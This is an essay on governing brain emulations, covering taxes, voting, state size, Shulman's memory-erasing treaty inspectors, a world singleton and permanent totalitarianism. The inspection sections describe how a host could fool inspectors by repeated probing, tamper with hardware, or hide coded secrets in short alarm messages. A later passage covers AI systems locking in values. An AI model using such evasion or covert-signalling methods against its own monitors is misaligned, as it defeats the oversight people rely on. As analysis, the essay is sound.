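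The need for such an authority would grow as emulations became cheaper. As long as running a captive emulation took thousands of chips, an agreement among the few countries with large data centres would probably be enough. Once a few ordinary machines could run one, pirates could operate almost anywhere, and theft would then be a strong case for common inspectors.

### Workers and taxpayers who leave as files

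Emulations could also cross borders willingly. In a talk on his book, Hanson pointed out that they could travel at the speed of light, like computer files. In practice, travel time would depend more on the capacity of the line. An early emulation's saved state might take weeks to send at 10 gigabits a second, but a line a hundred times faster would cut this to between two and seven hours. A lineage that already had a copy abroad might need to send only recent memories.

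If one country taxed emulations' wages and its neighbour did not, much of the workforce could leave within a day, but the computers, power stations and cooling pipes would stay. Since emulations on subsistence wages would spend nearly everything on hardware and energy, a government could tax those instead and raise most of the same revenue. It would still lose the tax on profits from rare skills, which could move with the workers.

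A national tax on hardware would work only until investors built the next data centres elsewhere. After six months, today's machines would still make up 79 percent of the world's hardware if the stock doubled every 18 months, but less than 2 percent if it doubled every month. A country could therefore tax hardware effectively without common rules for years if growth was slow, but only for a few months if it was very fast.

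Governments could agree on a minimum tax without creating a common tax office. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent for large multinational companies, with rules that let other countries collect some of the tax that a low-tax country does not. A similar agreement could cover lineages. It would need the support of the countries where lineages sold their work, but not of every country that might host their computers.

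Debts would require more cooperation between courts. Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse an emulation if another copy in her family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. For this to work across borders, a court in one country would have to accept a foreign court's finding that two emulations belonged to the same family. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of when they were copied and from whom, so states could build a shared register on those records.

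Crime would be harder to handle because a suspect could send a copy abroad and also stay at home, so arresting one would not stop the other. Bostrom and Shulman add that a superorganism could spread across several countries and survive anything a single state did to it. They suggest frustrating the group's goals or punishing whoever created it, instead of threatening its members. States could do this through mutual recognition if it covered most of the group's hardware. They would need a binding authority if some states profited from sheltering such groups and others could not persuade them to stop.

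### Manufactured majorities

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once we can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters, and a lineage of copies wants as many votes as all of them together. Each copy costs $1 an hour to run at human speed and proportionally less at slower speeds.

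| Voting rule | Cheapest way to get 50 million votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone present on election day has a vote | Run 50 million copies for an hour | $50 million |
| Voters must have lived in the country for a year | Run 50 million copies for a year at a thousandth of human speed | $440 million |
| The same, with votes weighted by speed | Run 50 million copies for a year at human speed | $440 billion |
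| Each lineage has one vote | Scan 50 million different people | Copying does not help |

These costs are for copies that don't work while they wait for the election. Copies with jobs would cover their own costs, so a lineage that was popular with employers could become a majority of voters without intending to.

Hanson thinks that giving each emulation one vote "works badly". He considers weighting votes by speed feasible, but notes that it would require intrusive monitoring. It would also make political power roughly proportional to spending on hardware. An official running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand times as many votes as a human.

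Giving each lineage one vote would stop anyone from gaining a majority by making copies, but a thousand lineages with a trillion members would have only a thousand votes against the humans' 50 million. Lineages could instead have seats in a separate chamber of parliament. Hanson observed in 1994 that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them.

Bostrom and Shulman would also allow a state to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies had the same moral status as other minds. This would reduce the incentive to make them, but it would penalise copies who had no say in their creation. An online reply, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, calls some of the proposals "too conservative, too anthropomorphic" and compares the list to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to changed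 circumstances. The criticism has some force for voting, which depends on counting separate people. It is weaker for emulations than for other digital minds, because emulations begin as copies of individual humans.

Each country could choose its own voting rule, so national law would be enough for national elections. Mutual recognition of citizenship might even do harm. Hanson thinks emulation societies may sell votes and citizenship, and if a country had to accept everyone its neighbour had naturalised, the neighbour could sell control of that country's elections.

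Countries that make decisions together by population would have to agree on how to count copies before they could trust the results of a vote. In the Council of the European Union, for example, many laws need the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population of about 450 million. If a member with 10 million people created 900 million copies and the EU counted them as residents, that country would have 67 percent of the total population. It would meet the population requirement alone, though it would still need the support of other governments. The members could avoid the problem by giving each country a fixed number of votes.

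### How large a state should be

Even if some problems require common rules, emulations might prefer to live in small states. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, explain the size of countries by a trade-off. A large country can spread the cost of courts, defence and other public goods over more taxpayers, but its people disagree more about what the government should do.

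Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, illustrates the trade-off with three regions, North, Centre and South, which have equal populations and incomes. Let f be the fixed cost of running a separate government, per inhabitant of one region. If the regions unite, each person pays f/3 instead and saves 2f/3. The union adopts the policies that the Centre prefers, because a majority likes them better than the North's or the South's. For each person in the North and South, living under those policies is a loss worth h. They will vote for the union only if:

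h ≤ 2f/3

However, the union benefits the three regions taken together whenever:

h ≤ f

The second limit is higher because everyone saves money but only people in the North and South bear the loss. Suppose f is $3,000 and h is $2,500. The union saves each person $2,000, so people in the Centre gain $2,000 and people in the North and South lose $500. The outer regions would vote to leave, even though the gains exceed the losses.

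The Centre could keep the union together by compensating the North and South. If each person in the Centre gave up $1,667, each person in the North and South could receive $833, and everyone would be $333 better off than under independence. Spolaore notes that such payments are rare, partly because it is hard to measure how much people dislike a policy. The Centre could also stop paying once the others had joined. Involving an outsider can make the promise credible. For example, a 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria allowed them to take disputes over the German-speaking province of Bolzano to the International Court of Justice.

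In the model, one world government would be most efficient if only cost mattered, but disagreement keeps countries smaller. Free trade also favours small countries, because they can sell to the whole world without governing it, while the threat of war favours large ones. Spolaore reports that better enforcement of international law can cause countries to break up, because they need less defence. Common rules against the theft of minds might likewise make it safer to live in a small state.

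Alesina and Spolaore's model is about humans, so applying it to emulations is an inference. If a thousand lineages did most of the work, a state might contain fewer kinds of people than a human country does, which would lower h and favour larger states. But lineages could still disagree with one another, and members of the same lineage might also disagree after years in different jobs or at different speeds.

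Population growth would have the opposite effect. A government with fixed costs of $30 billion costs each resident $3,000 in a region of 10 million people, but $3 in a region of 10 billion. Joining two regions of 10 billion would then save each resident only $1.50, so even a slight disagreement would be a reason to stay independent. Defence is an exception, because its cost depends on how strong the enemies are. Populous cities could therefore afford to govern themselves in peacetime but might want to unite against a threat.

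Speed also favours local government. Hanson estimates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. They would experience a delay of over three minutes while a signal travelled to the other side of the world and back. A parliament could not debate with such delays, although a distant one could still send out laws. If a police officer took a ten-hour flight instead of being transmitted as a file, more than a year would pass for the emulations at her destination before she arrived. This suggests that cities would have their own courts and police but could share a few general rules.

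Slow transport would also limit trade in physical goods. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, limited trade makes large countries more attractive only if borders are limiting it. Cities that traded little because of distance would gain little from joining the same state, since removing the border between them would not speed up transport.

### City-states in *The Age of Em*

Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few large city-states. Traffic limits the size of human cities, but emulations could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware. In the blog post *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, he estimates emulation communities might have about a trillion members. The main political units would therefore have far more people than any country today, but much less land.

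Hanson thinks these cities might use decision markets, in which people bet on the results of proposed policies and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. Auctions could allocate space and utilities. He does not expect politics to disappear, since shifting coalitions of lineages might dominate a city and make lobbying expensive.

Courts would have better evidence, because archived copies could help show what an emulation had known or intended. Short-lived police copies could search private information and report only the crimes they found. Hanson thinks a more efficient legal system might use prison less.

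He is less reassuring about war. Poverty would make it more likely, though most emulations would be older, which would make it less likely. With emulations living in a few big cities, there would probably be fewer small wars but more big ones. Even emulations with backups would fear the destruction war causes.

Hanson doesn't expect these cities to merge into a world state. He writes that strong global coordination could restrict copying but would require surveillance that would be hard to manage. He discusses stronger global governance only briefly in the book, as a variation on his main scenario.

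One reviewer objected that Hanson often assumes competition will lead people to adopt the best institutions, which is a dangerous assumption in forecasting. The assumption also lets him predict the success of prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades. The objection seems especially strong when applied to government. Spolaore stresses that voters, rulers and wars often produce inefficient borders, so even a much better arrangement might not replace the present one.

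Existing countries also have armies and laws, and some might refuse to let a foreign city absorb their industry. A city of a trillion emulations could remain part of the United States or China. If human owners stayed in charge, as Caplan expects, they might prefer that. If the era lasted only a year or two, as Hanson expects, governments working at human speed would have little time to negotiate new borders, and most emulations might spend the era governed by countries that exist now.

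## Treaties enforced by copies, and the case for and against one world authority

Two states may fail to agree on limiting emulations even if both would gain from it, because neither can check that the other is complying without seeing things the other wants to hide. An inspector who counts the emulations in a data centre can also learn what they are working on and how to attack the building.

This problem has already narrowed one treaty. In the nuclear test-ban talks that ended in 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union saw inspection as a cover for spying and offered three at most. The treaty they signed left out underground tests and banned only those in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. The Soviet fear of spying was reasonable. In 1999 American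 newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

Software is harder to inspect than bombs, because an emulation designing a weapon looks the same from outside as one doing accounts. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects better inspection methods to make treaties easier, but he is unsure whether digital technology would help on balance, because it also offers new ways to hide. Even a perfect lie detector could fail, because a leader could order her subordinates to cheat and then have her memory of the order erased.

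### Inspectors who forget

Shulman proposes making inspections safe by erasing the inspectors' memories of them. Suppose countries A and B agree that neither will run more than a billion emulations. Each picks an emulated inspector from a lineage it trusts and saves her state. They load both inspectors into a program that protects them from tampering and whose source code both countries have read. The inspectors then examine a data centre in B, where they see the same camera pictures and data. Either can raise an alarm without the other's consent, but only in a short public message. After the visit, the program returns both to their saved states, so they remember nothing of it.

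If all this works, B can let A's inspector look at everything. A then learns whether B has kept its promise, but learns B's secrets only if B has broken that promise.

| Part of the scheme | Purpose | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from each side's own lineage | Each country has someone present whom it trusts | Tests can establish loyalty, and it lasts for the whole visit |
| A shared program with open source code | Neither country can alter the other's inspector | The code has no hidden flaws, and the hardware runs it as written |
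| A joint view of the site | The host cannot show the inspectors different things | The pictures are real, and the host has no other site |
| Separate alarms | Neither inspector can silence the other | Outsiders can tell a true alarm from a false one |
| Short public messages | Inspectors cannot send secrets home | Nobody can hide a code in the wording or timing |
| Return to a saved state | Inspectors cannot reveal secrets later | No other record of the visit survives |

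A needs to trust only its own inspector, which is much easier than trusting B's because A can test her for years before the treaty begins. A visit of a few hours also leaves her little time to change her mind. But B could look for ways to fool her by hiding something lawful and seeing whether she noticed. If B tried one trick per visit and each had a 1 percent chance of working, B would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that worked within a hundred visits. Because she starts each visit in the same state, B could then reuse that trick to hide something unlawful. A could make this harder by choosing at random among many inspectors from several lineages.

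The hardware is a more serious weakness, because reading the source code does not show what the chips do. If B supplies the computer, B might secretly copy A's inspector or feed her false pictures. If A supplies it, B might fear a hidden transmitter. They could buy the chips together and take some apart. Running two inspectors might take about 40,000 of today's chips. If a saboteur had altered 1 percent of them, dissecting 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If he had altered only ten, they would have to dissect more than 10,000 for the same chance.

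Shulman's scheme would have to wait until emulations ran on much less hardware, because a team of emulations that needs a whole data centre to run cannot travel to inspect another. Until then, human inspectors could count the few sites large enough to run emulations, though they would remember what they saw.

The messages would have to be very limited. An inspector free to write a hundred letters and spaces could encode the positions of eleven buildings to within ten metres. If she could only report "violation" or "no violation" at a fixed time, she would need about 42 visits to encode one position, and roughly half of them would have to end in false alarms, which B would soon complain about.

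Inspectors might also lie about a violation to give their own country an excuse to attack. To check an accusation, the parties could use saved states to send in a fresh team with no memory of it and see whether that team reached the same conclusion. But if the host had removed the evidence in the meantime, the second team would find nothing and an honest inspector would look like a liar.

Forgetting also makes some violations harder to notice. A site that grows by 1 percent a week looks normal on every visit but grows by about two-thirds in a year. To catch this, each team would have to leave a measurement, such as the site's power use, for the next team. Each record makes inspection more effective but also reveals a little more about the host.

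The method would suit other digital inspectors too. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed the same idea for police work, with a digital mind that searches private computers and then discards its memories. A and B could train an AI inspector together, but both would then have to trust the training.

### What the inspectors would cost

Shulman notes that a government could run one loyal copy for each of its other residents. An inspector running at the same speed as the emulation she watches needs about as much hardware, so this would double the population the country had to run. One inspector for every hundred residents would add only 1 percent.

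The smaller force could still catch large projects. Suppose each inspector watches a resident chosen at random for an hour, then moves on to another. If the inspectors can watch a share q of the residents at once, and a forbidden project takes h hours of work, then:

chance of going unseen = (1 − q)^h

| Inspectors | Extra hardware | 100-hour project goes unseen | 1,000-hour project goes unseen |
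|---|---|---|---|
| One per resident | 100 percent | never | never |
| One per 100 residents | 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| One per 1,000 residents | 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
| One per 10,000 residents | 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent |

An unlicensed copy working round the clock would reach 1,000 hours in six weeks, so one inspector per hundred residents would almost certainly find it. The table assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognised only one in ten, one inspector per hundred residents would do no better than the table's figures for one per thousand. The table also covers only emulations the inspectors know about. To find a hidden data centre, they would have to track chips from the factory and look for unexplained power use.

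The growth lost to inspection matters most if some countries stay outside the treaty. If inspection used half of the members' hardware and halved their growth rate, they would fall behind as fast as a country that halved its growth rate by restricting copying. If it cut their growth rate by only 1 percent, an outsider that doubled its output every month would be about 9 percent larger after a year than a member that started at the same size. Light inspection would therefore be practical while rivals stayed out, but watching everyone would hardly be practical until all states had joined.

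### From inspection to government

Shulman expects that adding more lineages to the joint teams could turn this kind of treaty into a global singleton. That would take two large steps, because detecting a violation does not stop it.

Under a narrow, verified treaty, inspectors check one thing, such as the number of emulations, and governments decide how to respond to an alarm. If only two states have signed, each one's threat to resume copying may be enough to deter the other from cheating. If a hundred have signed and one cheats, each of the others would prefer that another state take on the burden of punishing it.

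A federation solves this with common courts and police that have power over a list of subjects. Its members keep their own laws on everything else, and sometimes their own armies. Some federations let members leave, as the European Union did with Britain in 2020, but the United States did not let its southern states secede in 1861.

A federation becomes a singleton once no member, group of members or outsider can successfully defy it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses treaties as one way a world of many powers could reach this point. The powers could gain much by avoiding wars and arms races and sharing out the resources of space. But they would have to verify compliance and agree on how to divide the gains, and each could hold out for a larger share.

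Copies would also have to staff the force that enforced the treaty. Suppose its weapons work only if officials from three of five lineages agree, and each lineage has a 5 percent chance of turning disloyal. If these chances are independent, the risk that disloyal officials could use the weapons is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent if one lineage held them alone. This protects only against separate betrayals, since three lineages whose officials were all loyal could still agree to rule the other two.

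Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. He adds that a catastrophe might speed up unification, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonial empires and the Soviet Union dissolved.

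### Why competition might eliminate what people value

A narrow treaty might prevent a war or an arms race. Bostrom's case for going further is that competition could slowly remove everything that makes life worthwhile, even if nobody ever fought.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines emulations that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialists. They rent modules from companies to do arithmetic or put their thoughts into words, and eventually executive modules make their decisions for them. Emulations who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so over time they lose out. The economy might end up rich and intricate but contain no one who was conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but spend their lives on dull, repetitive work because friendship, sport and jokes no longer help anyone to compete.

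People enjoy these things now partly because evolution has not yet adapted us to modern conditions. Few couples have as many children as they could support, but the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, have averaged about nine per woman. If conditions stayed the same for long enough, groups like this would make up a growing share of the population. This takes generations among humans, but emulations could copy themselves in days.

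Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as displays of ability, the way a peacock's tail displays his health. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, which copies would not need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would give employers better evidence of its ability than witty conversation does.

A ban on creating such competitors would probably fail, since some people alive today would give up leisure to have more copies. Bostrom prefers to change the incentives with taxes and subsidies. Suppose there are equal numbers of minds built from modules, which produce 100 units each, and whole human-like minds, which produce 80. A 10 percent tax on the modular minds could fund a 12.5 percent subsidy for the human-like ones, and each mind would then receive 90 units. The economy would still use modules where they helped most.

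But this country would produce 90 units per mind, while a neighbour populated only by modular minds would produce 100. Selection would have stopped among individuals but would continue among countries, as it would between those that restrict copying and those that permit it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently, because it would have no rivals.

The argument depends on how fast the economy grows and how long that growth lasts. If output doubled every 18 months instead of every month, the neighbour would pull ahead slowly enough to leave time for an agreement. If early emulations are closed boxes, as Hanson assumes, nobody could exchange their modules, and the era might end before anyone learned how. Bostrom grants that the most efficient unit might be roughly a whole human mind, because its parts work best together. He claims only that we have no strong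 reason to expect competition to produce a good outcome.

The case for a singleton also depends on what losing means. Bostrom distinguishes between people who lose everything and people who keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks. If defence takes few resources, a small country could ignore its rivals' growth and live as it liked. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the fast growers would use up resources that others could have used for better lives. Someone who cares mainly about existing people, and not about how strangers use resources that nobody yet owns, need not agree and would have less reason to want a singleton.

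### A race to the stars

The largest unowned resources are in space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists who send out "seeds", small craft that settle at a star, build an economy there and launch more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights to empty star systems, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. The colonists at the front must therefore be those who travel fastest on average:

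average speed = distance between stops / (time spent growing + time in flight)

They choose their stops, flight speed and waiting time to maximize this, provided that at least one seed from each colony survives to found another. If more than one regularly survived, they could launch earlier and pull ahead. So a colony at the front may send out trillions of seeds and expect only one to survive.

For example, suppose colonies are ten light-years apart, each flight takes 20 years, and each colony grows for 80 years before launching. The front advances ten light-years per century. A second group of colonists wants to keep half of its wealth for comfortable lives. If wealth doubles every ten years at that stage, the second group can launch just as many seeds by waiting ten years longer, and its front moves at 91 percent of the first group's speed. After a million years it is about 9,000 light-years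 behind. If both groups set out in the same direction, nearly every star the slower group reached would already have an owner.

If the two groups set out in opposite directions, though, the slower one could settle stars nine-tenths as far away as the faster one could, and could probably keep them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. He expects life at the front to be hard and without luxuries, but thinks the colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in it. He sees at least a 5 percent chance that all his assumptions will hold for at least 5 percent of our descendants.

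Coordination would have to come before colonists were out of reach. While the economy near Earth is growing quickly, a later and richer expedition could overtake anyone who left without permission. Once growth slows, a fast colonist with a long head start could ignore the government at home. Hanson also finds that colonists who wanted to stay at the front would not leave until growth had slowed. The race to colonize the stars is therefore a poor reason to set up a world authority in a hurry while growth is very fast.

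Bostrom suggests that a singleton could control colonists it could no longer reach by sending out only minds that wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass this desire on to their descendants. These colonists would have to remain loyal for millions of years, rather than the afternoon required of Shulman's inspectors. If nobody knew how to make loyalty last that long, the singleton could postpone colonisation until someone did.

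### A government with no rivals

Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. According to its abstract, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

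In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether it was luck that none of the worst regimes lasted long in its worst form. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, so he regards succession as the main obstacle to a regime's survival. A totalitarian state also has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries or fall behind them, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and political movement towards a world government.

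Emulation could solve the succession problem, because an emulated dictator would not age and her staff could restart her from a copy saved in the week she took power. Loyal copies could fill the police and the army. Emulation might also weaken the second safeguard while other countries still existed. A copied engineer could study foreign research, write down a useful design and be deleted before foreign ideas affected her loyalty. Shulman acknowledges the danger, writing that the same copies could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

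In his chapter, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand, a figure he repeats in a post on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if it falls to one. He calls these figures guesses, but they show how much weight he gives to rival states. He fears that exaggerated worries about other disasters could become the excuse for unification.

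Others think the risk is smaller. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside rivals, resistance at home and social change. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance below 1 percent in a very simplified calculation. Whoever controlled loyal copies would find each step towards such a regime easier.

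Readers of Caplan's 2005 Econlib post argued about whether a constitution could keep a world federation from becoming a tyranny. One objected that governments already ignore written limits on their power and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Another, Herb Kahler, answered that a world federation would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers and no army for a would-be dictator to corrupt. Kahler's argument works for a federation that has only police, but not for Shulman's singleton, whose enforcers would have to be strong enough to defeat any member.

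The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* supports globalisation but opposes a world state. A central objection is that people harmed by a world state's policies could not "vote with their feet". The paper also argues that voters, who already know little about national politics, would know even less about world politics. Emulations could find it easier to leave than humans ever have, because they could move as files. A single world state would remove that option, but a federation whose members had different laws would preserve much of it. Members could share a rule against stealing minds and still compete over taxes, working hours and the right to make copies.

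### When nobody can correct a mistake

Even a well-meaning world authority could do permanent harm by enforcing the wrong values. A world constitution written in 1750 would probably have protected slavery. Countries abolished slavery at different times, and early abolitionists could point to places that managed without it.

Copied officials would make such mistakes harder to correct. An inspector restored every day from a state saved in 2050 would still have the opinions of 2050 a century later. That is useful for guarding a weapons store, but dangerous for judges or legislators, whose views ought to change when they hear better arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could allow an institution to preserve its values for millions of years or more through a similar mechanism, using digital storage with error correction to keep the values of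 its AI systems from drifting.

Hanson has raised related objections to world government in more recent blog posts. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal. To live to 83, she would have to go about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. Similarly, if a world government had a 0.1 percent chance each year of adopting a policy that destroyed civilisation, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If ten separate governments each ran the same risk but could destroy only themselves, the chance that all ten would fail in that time would be about 1 percent, and survivors could resettle the empty territory. The advantage of separate states is smaller if one of them could destroy the others in a war, which is the danger a singleton is meant to remove.

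Hanson also expects large systems to decay as they age, just as old software becomes harder to change. A decaying company eventually loses its customers to a newer one, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it. He worries that the world's elites already share so much of one culture that harmful customs can spread everywhere before anyone sees the results. He also thinks a world government might forbid colonists to leave the solar system, because they would escape its control. The cosmic commons would then go unused instead of being wasted in a race.

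Bostrom agrees that a bad singleton would lack these corrections, but suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies within its borders. In his proposal, it would allow experiments and intervene only if they threatened its constitution. This would preserve variety in ordinary life but would not help correct a flawed constitution, because the singleton would stop the experiments that might reveal the flaw.

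### Which arguments require a singleton

The arguments for global authority support different amounts of it, and the dangers also grow as the authority becomes harder to defy.

| Concern | Narrow verified treaty | Federation | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| States cannot check one another's promises | Enough if members can respond to cheating themselves | Useful if nobody wants to pay for punishment | More than this requires |
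| Competition removes valued ways of life | Slows it if all serious competitors join | Prevents it while members cannot leave and outgrow the rest | Could prevent it permanently |
| Colonists race for the stars | Works while colonists are within reach | Works while colonists are within reach | Could continue to work if colonists' loyalty lasts |
| A tyranny becomes permanent | Small risk if inspectors can only report | Depends on whether members keep their own forces | Greatest risk |
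| People lose exit and foreign examples | Mostly unaffected | Depends on how much members' laws differ | Lost unless the singleton preserves variety |

A federation might reduce the danger by making its powers expire. Members could encrypt the inspectors' saved states so that the inspectors could run only if most members renewed their keys each year. If the authority became oppressive, members could refuse to renew, and the inspectors would stop running. This safeguard works only if the authority cannot make unencrypted copies, so it again depends on trusted hardware.

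A right to withdraw that lets a country escape a tyrant also lets it leave to make as many copies as it likes, which would restart the competition that Bostrom fears. Requiring several members to act together would reduce this problem but not remove it.

In later writing, Bostrom argues that some future invention might let a few people devastate civilisation unless governments watched everyone, and he makes his support for global governance depend on how likely this danger is. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his argument. A commenter defends him by quoting his statement that the strength of this reason for global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the world is vulnerable in this way.

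Caplan guesses that moving from today's many countries to a single world state would raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1 to 25 percent. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as competition destroying everything people value, then by these rough figures a world state is worth creating only if it lowers the chance of that destruction by about 25 percentage points. Caplan did not consider officials whom a government could copy and reset. Including them would probably raise his estimate for a world state, and perhaps for separate countries too.
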